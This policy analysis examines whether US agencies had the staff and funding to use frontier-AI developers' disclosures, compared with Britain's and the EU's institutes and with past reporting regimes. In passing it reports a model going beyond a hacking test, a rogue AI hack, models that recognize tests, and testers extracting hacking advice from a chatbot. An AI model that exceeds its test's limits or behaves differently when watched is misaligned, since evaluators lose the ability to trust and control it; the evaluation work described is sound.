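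The analysts might have had less work than this. Fifteen companies was the maximum, and some might have owned a large cluster without training a large model. A company with nothing new to report could have said so in a short notice. BIS expected all companies together to spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 83 hours per filing, so it probably did not expect 319 new pages every quarter. With only five companies, the analysts would have had 180 hours for each filing, enough for a light test if they had the skills and access. With 30 companies, they would have had 30 hours, too few even for the reading and questions in the table.

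Contractors would have made a bigger difference. BIS requested $4.8 million for outside services to support the developer reports. If it had spent it all on specialists at $400,000 a year each, it could have hired 12 and added 360 hours to each filing. Some of the money was for data and secure systems, so the real gain would have been smaller. But the request could still have paid for light checks of many reports, so its rejection mattered more than the loss of three analysts suggests.

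AI can also speed up the reading. A model could compare a new filing with the last one in minutes, though BIS would need a secure system before giving a model trade secrets. The larger difficulty in 2026 would be the pace of releases. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, released Opus 5.5 with its own system card on 22 September (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Under BIS's schedule, companies would have sent notices on 15 October and 15 January. The notices would have warned BIS of large training runs, but test results could easily have arrived after a model's release.

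### What $10 million would buy

The institute's $10 million a year would cover far more than two salaries. BIS's request implies that each person-year of AI work costs about $235,000 to $252,000, including pay, benefits, rent, travel and equipment but not contractors or help from other agencies. At $250,000 each, $10 million would pay for 40 people. At NIST's average for pay and benefits alone, it would pay for 58.

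Not all 40 would test models. If a quarter of them managed the office, wrote guidance or ran its security, the other 30 would have 54,000 hours a year for testing. The number of models they could cover depends on how thorough they were. The next table uses three levels:

- a light test takes 160 hours, as in the example of Mythos 5.1
- a deep test of one subject takes 1,100 hours, the time METR spent at Anthropic
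- a deep test of five subjects, such as hacking, biology, chemistry, AI research and safeguards, takes 5,500 hours

METR was studying a company's research rather than a model's hacking skills, so 1,100 hours is only a rough guide to the second level. The table gives annual staff costs in millions of dollars, excluding computing costs.

| Models tested each year | Light test | One subject in depth | Five subjects in depth |
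|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| 45 | 1.3 | 9.2 | 45.8 |

With $10 million, the institute could lightly test every frontier model that American companies release, or examine about ten models a year in depth across all five subjects. It could not examine even one model from each of 15 companies in that depth, let alone three. Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 systems in roughly its first two years, or about 15 a year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though it may not have studied them all in the same depth.

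The estimates rest on the assumption that no test reduces the work needed for the next, which is too pessimistic. The institute reused its 2024 tests on a second model within weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month exercise that covered four developers, after each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Reuse works less well for testing safeguards and models that recognize tests, because testers have to keep inventing new attacks and more realistic tasks.

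Computing adds relatively little to the cost of short tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. The institute's 2024 hacking test involved 400 attempts of up to 100 messages each. If the model read 50,000 tokens before each message and wrote 1,000, a 100-message attempt would cost $44 and all 400 would cost $17,600. Ten tests of that size on three models would cost about $530,000, roughly half the staff cost of examining one model in depth. Longer tasks and teams of agents would cost much more. Developers sometimes provide the computing free, as Anthropic did for METR, but accepting it would make an agency more dependent on the company.

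Pay is a bigger uncertainty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs, and AI companies want to hire the same experts. Bot Mutiny reported that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. If the government had to spend $500,000 on each person to compete, every figure in the table would double, and $10 million would pay for in-depth tests of about five models a year.

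## What did better-funded institutes abroad do with their money?

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American institute's annual budget. It has hired around 100 people, tested dozens of models and built software that testers in other countries now use. But it has no legal right to access models, and in September 2026 it lost early access to new American models for several weeks after the White House intervened. The European Union's AI Office can now demand access and fine companies that refuse, though it has fewer technical specialists than the British institute.

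### What Britain paid for

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute in November 2023. It started with £100 million ($126 million), more than ten times the American institute's first allocation, as Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out in *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*.

The AI Security Institute now puts its funding at £66 million a year. A New York Times article in The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gives its total government backing as £360 million, or about $480 million. At that exchange rate, the annual budget in dollars is

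$$£66\ \text{million}\times\frac{480}{360}=\$88\ \text{million}$$

That is 8.8 times the $10 million that Congress lets NIST spend on the American institute, and eight times the $11.0 million that NIST reported later. The Associated Press also put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one in November 2026, according to ABC News. The gap may widen, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the British institute another £120 million in October.

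The AI Security Institute's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute now claims more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy and operations. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all, so the technical figure may be slightly high. Even so, a rough estimate from the American institute's budget suggests it could afford only 29 to 58 staff in total.

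Britain hired these people without matching private salaries. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). This is more than the $157,982 that BIS planned to pay its senior analyst, but many of the staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called the job a "tour of duty". If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, or 22% of the annual budget. That leaves most of the budget for computing, other staff and outside research, for which the institute has more than £15 million in grants.

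The UK institute's early hires probably helped with recruitment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. She also advised the prime minister, which gave the institute a direct way to share its findings with the top of government.

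The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It cannot spend that sum, and it shares the machines with other users. The machines are most useful for research and for running open-weight models, since companies such as Anthropic keep their best models on computers they control.

### What the British institute produced

The institute published its first test results in May 2024, six months after Sunak announced it. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own. All the models tested were already public. The institute has since studied more than 30 systems, many of them before release.

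In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it would find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. This was its quickest known work. That spring it also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. Building such a test takes far more engineering than downloading 40 public hacking challenges, as the American institute did in 2024.

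The safeguards team uses its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix the problems and report back. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. That count is a fair measure of the testers' work but a poor measure of how much safer the models became, because it leaves out how serious the flaws were and how many the companies fixed.

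Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, may be its most widely useful product. The institute released it for free in 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. A small office can therefore use the British software and spend its own money on writing tests.

The AI Security Institute has also had time for research beyond testing individual models. It compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models, and found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this result to estimate how long it has to fix its computers before anyone can download a model that could attack them. The institute also published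 a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

These results are good evidence that money matters, but the two institutes did similar work when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024. Britain's extra money seems to have bought more and harder tests. Even so, British testers made the mistake of leaving internet access on when Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking test. The British institute also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the public cannot judge all the work it paid for.

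### No right to test

The British institute cannot make a company hand over a model or answer questions. According to the New York Times, its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so it probably learns some of this informally, but only what companies choose to share.

Companies had to answer BIS's survey, but BIS had no team of specialists to judge their answers. Irving's staff could have recognized a doubtful answer about how a model was trained, but they could not have made the company explain it.

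The British institute managed well without legal powers for most of its existence. Companies got free expert testing, and ministers got early warning of what new models could do. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute already had pre-release access to recent core frontier models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

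According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic had made the model available only to a group of American organizations, and said it was working with the US government to expand access.

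On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the request was made to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and also "because they're American companies". Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

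The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

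A bigger British budget would not have prevented this, and a British law might not have either. Parliament can regulate a company that sells its models in Britain, but it would have had trouble forcing an American company to defy the US government over a model available only to Americans.

British politicians disagree about whether to try. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. They include the lack of powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims, require incident reports and halt a release. None of the ten is a shortage of money, although the committee also warned that the government could not manage AI safety without the right skills. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute's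 assessment differs from its own.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing in December. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to models developed abroad (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). His worry is reasonable for a country that depends on them, but the events of September show that Britain can lose access without passing any law.

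In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department the institute belonged to. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". The £120 million that followed in October suggests that the institute kept its political support. By the end of November the institute was warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and aren't reliably proven to work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027.

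### The EU's new powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how those powers are meant to work.

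The office starts by demanding documents, such as reports on a model and summaries of its training data. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the company must provide access, including to source code if necessary. If the office finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce it or, in an extreme case, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion.

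Before August, the EU, like Britain, had to wait for an invitation. When a member of the European Parliament asked about Mythos in 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, also reports Virkkunen's count of more than 140 people in the office, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

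By August the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had a combined 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. Pour Demain, a think tank, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. A commentary in the European Business Review asked for more than 200 in the two units, because Virkkunen had promised that many to enforce the EU's law on online platforms.

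Whether 40 people are enough depends on the AI Office's workload. The estimate used earlier for the American institute was 5,500 hours for a deep examination of one model in five subjects. At that rate, 40 people working 1,800 hours a year could examine about 13 models if they did nothing else. The AI Office may need fewer examinations than that, because it evaluates a model only when the documents fall short or the panel raises an alarm. But the same staff must read the documents, and the office also enforces rules on copyright and on certain AI systems built into large online platforms.

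The law lets the AI Office borrow experts, and its scientific panel has 60 of them. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the office has to compete for them with Britain, the United States and the AI companies. After four months, it is too early to tell whether the office can use its powers well.

The table sets out what each office had. The BIS row describes its position under Biden's order.

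| Office | Staff for the work | Can it demand answers? | Can it demand a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American institute | Perhaps 29 to 58 | No | No | No |
| BIS | Three analysts requested, none funded | Yes | Not under its proposed rule | No |
| British institute | About 100 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | 71 in two units | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, since August 2026 | It can restrict or withdraw a model |

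### Was the United States really last?

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024) compared the announced funding for AI safety institutes in five places. The United States came last, with at most $10 million, behind Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore. The group acknowledged that the comparisons were not "apples to apples" and that American funding would be "middling at best" on an annual basis. The United States ranked last because the comparison used each government's total announced funding, regardless of how many years it was meant to cover.

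The American $10 million was a one-year limit, whereas Britain's first £100 million ($126 million) was a lump sum. That is $63 million a year if spread over two years, or $31.5 million a year over four. The EU had not specified how long its initial budget would last, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five years. If the budget covered only two years, the annual figure would be two and a half times as high.

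Newer comparisons have the same problem. The New York Times compared Britain's £360 million with the roughly $10 million the American institute would receive in 2026, a ratio of 48 to one. The ratio of annual budgets is less than nine to one. Britain's extra £120 million will cause similar confusion if people add it to a single year's budget.

The offices also do different jobs. Britain's institute gives grants and studies persuasion, and the American one writes voluntary guidance and helps with government purchasing. Much of the EU's AI Office enforces a law that covers far more than dangerous capabilities, so its whole budget would be a poor measure of what the EU spends on testing frontier models. The office's safety unit is more comparable to the other two institutes.

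Money spent elsewhere in government is harder to correct for. The American institute's budget leaves out the rest of NIST's AI research and the experts the institute borrows from the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies. Britain's £66 million leaves out work by its intelligence agencies and, apparently, the public supercomputers. In October 2026 the Treasury also announced £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A full count would raise both countries' totals, but nobody has shown that it would close the gap.

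The Center for AI Policy also compared safety funding with private investment in AI, which makes the United States look worse because its companies invest so much. The comparison is a reasonable measure of a government's priorities, but a poor guide to what testing costs. Evaluating a model takes about the same number of hours whether its developer raised $1 billion or $100 billion. The cost depends more on how many models the government wants to test and how thoroughly.

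After these corrections, the United States was probably not last, but it was far behind Britain. The British institute's annual budget was about eight times that of the US office, which had a similar purpose, and what is known of their staffing roughly fits that ratio. The gap is striking because most of the leading developers outside China are American.

The Center for AI Policy also argued, independently of the ranking, that testing methods will stay immature unless governments pay to develop them. Opponents of compulsory testing often cite that immaturity as an objection. Britain has since paid for some of the development and released Inspect for free, so the United States can use the results without matching Britain's budget. It still has to pay its own staff to run the tests and to write any that depend on American secrets.

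## Do disclosures go unused when the agency receiving them is short of capacity?

Some disclosures do go unused when the agency receiving them is short of capacity. In 2024 a typical search of BIS's export data took 59 hours, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent about three years filing away companies' warnings about their own chemicals. But criminal investigators regularly use old bank reports that nobody studied when they arrived, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite having about 3,500 employees and detailed warnings. This section relies on these cases because Trump revoked the AI order before BIS had finished its reporting rule. California has collected reports from frontier developers since January 2026, but it is too early to judge how well the state uses them.

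### BIS's export data

Companies already send BIS a great deal of information in their export license applications, which state what they are selling and to whom. They filed 14,966 applications in 2006 and 38,398 in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that this was an increase of "over 250%", but the true figure is much lower:

$$\frac{38{,}398-14{,}966}{14{,}966}\approx 157\%$$

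The 2023 total was 257% of the 2006 total, which is probably where the mistake came from.

BIS handles this work with two main computer programs, one for license applications and one for investigations, which date from 2006 and 2008. In August 2024, the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which was investigating why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons, asked BIS for a demonstration. The subcommittee's *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024) concluded that BIS could not afford the systems it needed to analyze all the data available to it.

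Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time. Some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company listed as "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches, exported the results to Excel and combined their spreadsheets. Investigators had to open each file by hand because their system could not search the text inside documents.

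BIS said that a search for companies of interest, including usable shipment data, took 59 hours on average. It promised to cut this to about two hours if Congress provided another $4.0 million a year for contractors and help from other agencies. If each search took 59 hours of work, one analyst could complete about 30 a year, compared with 900 at two hours each. Some of the 59 hours may have been waiting time, in which case the gain would be smaller. Congress funded neither this request nor the one for AI.

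*Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 report from the think tank CSIS, reported that the main databases at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) crashed routinely and that analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Excel. BIS staff estimated that they spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analyzing it. CSIS proposed spending about $25 million a year for five years on better technology, which it thought could make analysts five to ten times as productive.

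BIS later gave Senate staff a similar estimate of $25 million a year for four years, or $100 million at once. Yet in March 2024 it had asked Congress for only $3.5 million to start replacing the two old applications, while offering to cut $5.3 million from its other computing and telecommunications spending. Because BIS did not request the full amount in that budget, Congress never had to decide on it.

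Both CSIS and the subcommittee relied heavily on BIS employees, who had reason to want better computers. But the Senate staff also saw the faults themselves, and the search's inability to recognize "Inc." seems to be a matter of fact, not opinion.

### More suspects than inspectors

BIS officials did use the information for its first purpose, processing tens of thousands of license applications a year. They had much more trouble combining records to find smugglers. CSIS cited a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that had the same phone number as a supplier to the Russian military. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military could sometimes set up a front company in days, while the US government might take years to expose it.

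CSIS found that even with poor tools, analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than enforcement staff could inspect. Faster searches would not have been enough, so it recommended another 48 enforcement positions at $18.4 million a year and $1.2 million for classified office space, bringing its whole proposal to $44.6 million a year.

The chip trade with Armenia illustrates the shortage of inspectors. Four large American chipmakers exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, and public reports had already identified the country as a route to Russia. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, BIS made only five on-site checks in Armenia over fiscal 2022 and 2023 to see whether buyers were diverting goods to Russia. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries. Its officials said they would do many more checks if they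 could hire more officers.

Half of the findings in the subcommittee's report concern powers that BIS had and did not use, so a lack of money does not explain everything in it. BIS could have required chip companies to submit their export-control programs for regular review, but it preferred voluntary cooperation. It reviewed four such programs at semiconductor-related companies between the start of fiscal 2022 and May 2024. BIS also admitted that it had never charged a company with a "knowing" violation for ignoring a high probability that its goods would be diverted. It could have brought one such case with the lawyers it had, though it might have needed more to bring many.

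The AI reports would have gone to the same agency, but at most 15 companies would have filed each quarter, so its analysts could have found any report in a minute without a modern database.

Security is a more direct worry. BIS told Congress that without new systems it would "continue experiencing significant cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Developers would have sent BIS details of how they protected their model weights, and the secure system for collecting those details was part of the unfunded AI request.

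### The warnings about Madoff

The SEC had far more people and legal power than BIS would have had for AI. In November 2005 Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the SEC a paper called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud", which listed about 30 reasons to doubt Bernard Madoff's results. Madoff was paying existing clients with money from new ones. He continued until December 2008, when he ran short of cash and confessed.

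The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009, in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The agency conducted three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff had made the trades he reported.

During one examination, they drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry regulator, for trading data. They never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. An expert working for the inspector general concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud.

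The unsent letter supports the underfunding argument, since an agency that expects to have no time to read something may not ask for it. But the SEC could have made time to check one man's trades, and its inspector general put more blame on inexperienced staff and poor planning. Two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time and didn't know it until he told them. More examiners with the same training might have made the same mistakes, but one who understood options trading could have seen that the strategy was implausible.

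The comparison with AI is imperfect because Markopolos was an outsider who had already done the analysis, while developers would have been describing their own work. Still, BIS's trade analysts, like the SEC's examiners, could have demanded an answer without being able to tell whether it made sense.

### Chemical companies and the EPA

American chemical companies have to report on their own products, as AI developers did under Biden's order. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. In *EPA Chemical Reviews*, published in January 2023, GAO reported that the EPA typically finished reviewing new chemicals on time in less than 10% of cases from 2017 to 2022. GAO attributed the missed deadlines partly to poor workforce planning, a problem it later found at BIS too.

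The effect of a late review depends on whether the company must wait for it. Until 2016, a company could generally start production after 90 days if the EPA had not acted, so a shortage of reviewers helped new chemicals reach the market. Congress then required companies to wait for a decision, and the same shortage began to keep chemicals off the market. Companies have complained loudly about the delays, which give them a reason to support a larger EPA budget. Under Biden's order, AI developers did not have to wait for anyone to read their reports, so they would have lost nothing if BIS had fallen behind.

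Companies must also tell the EPA promptly if they learn that a chemical they already sell may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. This is the closest of these precedents to a developer reporting that its model has a dangerous ability. In November 2021, Sharon Lerner reported in The Intercept that the EPA had received at least 1,240 such reports since January 2019 and had published only one. EPA scientists told her that the reports were generally not reaching the databases they used to assess chemicals. The agency blamed a lack of resources and resumed publication in 2022.

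Companies had sent in evidence of possible harm, as the law required, but the people who assess chemicals often could not find it. This is strong evidence for the underfunding argument.

The same kind of report can have large effects when officials follow up on it. In 1998, 3M told the EPA that it had found PFOS, a chemical used in its Scotchgard fabric protector, in the blood of the general population. EPA officials pressed the company for more data, and 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making the chemical, although the EPA had not banned it.

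### Bank reports that nobody reads on arrival

Banks must tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. FinCEN had about 270 employees in 2019, when it received more than two million of these suspicious-activity reports. Even if every employee had spent 1,800 hours a year reading them and done nothing else, each report would have got about 15 minutes:

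$$\frac{270\times 1{,}800}{2{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.24\ \text{hours}$$

FinCEN puts suspicious activity reports in a database that other agencies can search, along with banks' reports of large cash transactions. It does not try to read all the suspicious activity reports itself. Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, said that more than 12,000 people at over 350 federal, state and local agencies had access to the database and ran about 30,000 searches a day.

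For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), GAO asked investigators at six federal law enforcement agencies about the database of banks' reports. More than 72% had used the reports in their work between 2015 and 2018, and they found them useful for identifying suspects and criminal networks. A report with no apparent value when a bank filed it could become useful years later, when an investigator searched for the customer's name.

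GAO's count of investigators who used the database is good evidence that a report can be useful even if the receiving agency doesn't analyze it at once. It does not show that most reports are useful, because every investigator could find the database helpful without ever opening most of them.

The database is also more useful for solving crimes than for preventing them. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used more than 2,100 leaked reports to show that major banks kept moving money for suspicious customers after reporting them. The government had the information while the money was still moving, but the transfers often continued.

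This approach would work less well for AI reports. FinCEN can match names and account numbers across millions of similar forms, whereas BIS expected a few dozen long technical documents a year. The AI reports might still have helped investigators establish what a developer had known before an accident. But FinCEN's reports are useful largely because thousands of people outside FinCEN can search them, and BIS had made no similar arrangement to share the AI reports, even with the institute.

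### California's reports from AI developers

California now has a small version of the reporting system that Biden wanted. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, according to a California State Senate press release. These include major cyberattacks, loss of control of a model, and threats from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that a model helped create.

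Large developers must also summarize their assessments of whether their internal use of frontier models could cause a catastrophe. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that links to the reporting portal, says these summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. CalMatters (2025), a news site, reported that the law's main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Members of the public can also submit incident reports.

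Cal OES mostly prepares for and responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its cybersecurity center is a natural place for the portal, but the law that created the center, as published by FindLaw, defines its primary mission as reducing the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents. The center's staff should be well placed to understand a report about a model that broke into a computer network, but they would probably need outside help with one about a biological virus.

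The best evidence about staffing is in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). For the fiscal year starting in July 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed two positions and $618,000 for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, out of 1,914 positions in the office. The stated purpose was to set up channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries. The agenda does not list analysts or money for testing. Newsom also proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53. In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both requests open.

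California, like Biden, assigned the work before funding it. Companies' duties began six months before the fiscal year in which the new positions would start. The state administration said the bill's cost estimate had left out Cal OES because legislators amended the bill late.

The two positions proposed for Cal OES are close to the number BIS wanted for its developer reports, but BIS also planned to spend $4.8 million on outside services. California's proposed budget for Cal OES is about an eighth of that sum and has to cover everything, including staff.

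The office may need only minutes to read an incident report. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the law requires a report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Finding out what happened would take much longer, and a short description might not reveal that there was anything more to find.

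*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the choices California faces as it puts the law into effect. It also argues that the state must ensure that companies give it enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of the report's authors, has since gone to work at Cal OES, so the office has at least one employee who has studied frontier AI policy.

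If Cal OES has too few staff to read the reports, few other people can read them instead. The law exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests, so journalists and independent researchers cannot obtain them that way. State officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. They could ask the institute for its opinion on a difficult case, but the institute also has a small staff.

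Some important events never reach Cal OES. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by an OpenAI system that year, so extra analysts at Cal OES would have had no required report to study. Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the narrower approach a mistake.

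Newsom has since moved to have organizations outside the government do more of the checking. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites a law he signed in September that lets the state certify independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks. In November his administration recommended making such reviews compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use, and widening the duty to report incidents, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under this plan, the state could rely partly on outside experts, but it would still need enough of its own to tell a careful review from a careless one. Wider reporting would also give Cal OES more work.

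SB 53 requires the office to publish an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. The first summary should give outsiders an idea of how many reports the office receives, though a count of reviewed incidents will not show how thoroughly the office examined them.

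## Would more money have mattered without more legal power?

More money would have helped the government understand frontier models even without new legal powers, but it would not have given the government authority to stop a release. With a few more specialists, BIS could have read every report it expected, so the claim that full disclosure would have gone unused is too strong. The groups that lobbied for more funding did not make that claim. Testing a model still required the company's consent, and stopping its release required a law that the Commerce Department did not use for this purpose until June 2026.

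### The argument in steps

1. Oversight of frontier AI requires information about the models, people who can analyze it, and someone able and willing to act on the analysis.
2. Biden's order gave the government some of the information.
3. BIS and the institute lacked the staff, skills, computing and secure systems to analyze it.
4. Fuller disclosure by developers would therefore have changed little.

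The conclusion follows only if weak analysis puts a ceiling on everything else. Suppose information ($I$), analysis ($A$) and power to act ($P$) each get a score from 0 to 1, and oversight is only as good as the lowest:

$$O=\min(I,A,P)$$

If information scores 0.5, analysis 0.1 and power 0.3, oversight scores 0.1, the lowest of the three. Complete disclosure would raise information to 1 but leave oversight at 0.1. Better analysis could raise oversight to 0.3, but more analysts could not raise it further without more legal power.

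If the three scores multiply instead, complete disclosure would double oversight from 0.015 to 0.03, however weak the analysis. These numbers are invented, but both models describe part of what happens. A claim about how well a company guards its weights is of little use until an expert checks it, which fits the ceiling model. A report showing that a company never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would be useful to almost any official who read it, which fits the multiplication model.

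### Who has argued this

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that information about new AI capabilities is "only useful if it can be interpreted and contextualized properly". It called for Congress to give the institute $59.2 million a year. It also called for whistleblower protection and a plan for compulsory reporting in case voluntary sharing failed. Both measures were meant to get more information to the government, which suggests that the researchers thought disclosure was useful.

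Other advocates made a simpler case for funding. In *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto called NIST "chronically underfunded" and urged Congress to grant the extra $47.7 million for AI. More than 90 groups supported NIST's request, including OpenAI, the software company Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union. Robusto wrote about standards and testing, and did not discuss the reports that developers owed BIS.

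The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) called Biden's proposals a step in the right direction but far too small. Kraprayoon and colleagues also wanted more money for BIS, mainly to catch people smuggling AI chips to China. BIS came closer to the strong claim when it told Congress it could not carry out the reporting requirements without new funds.

Similar complaints followed Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, one expert warned against relying on early access when the federal workforce was limited. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that Trump had not said how the testing agencies would be staffed, though neither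 it nor the expert argued that access would be worthless.

### The power to stop a release

Under Biden's order, the final decision would have stayed with the developer however good the institute's analysis was. An October 2024 national security memo directed the institute to tell the developer if an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, and to pass on any recommendations (White House, 2024). Even a much larger budget would not have obliged the developer to follow them.

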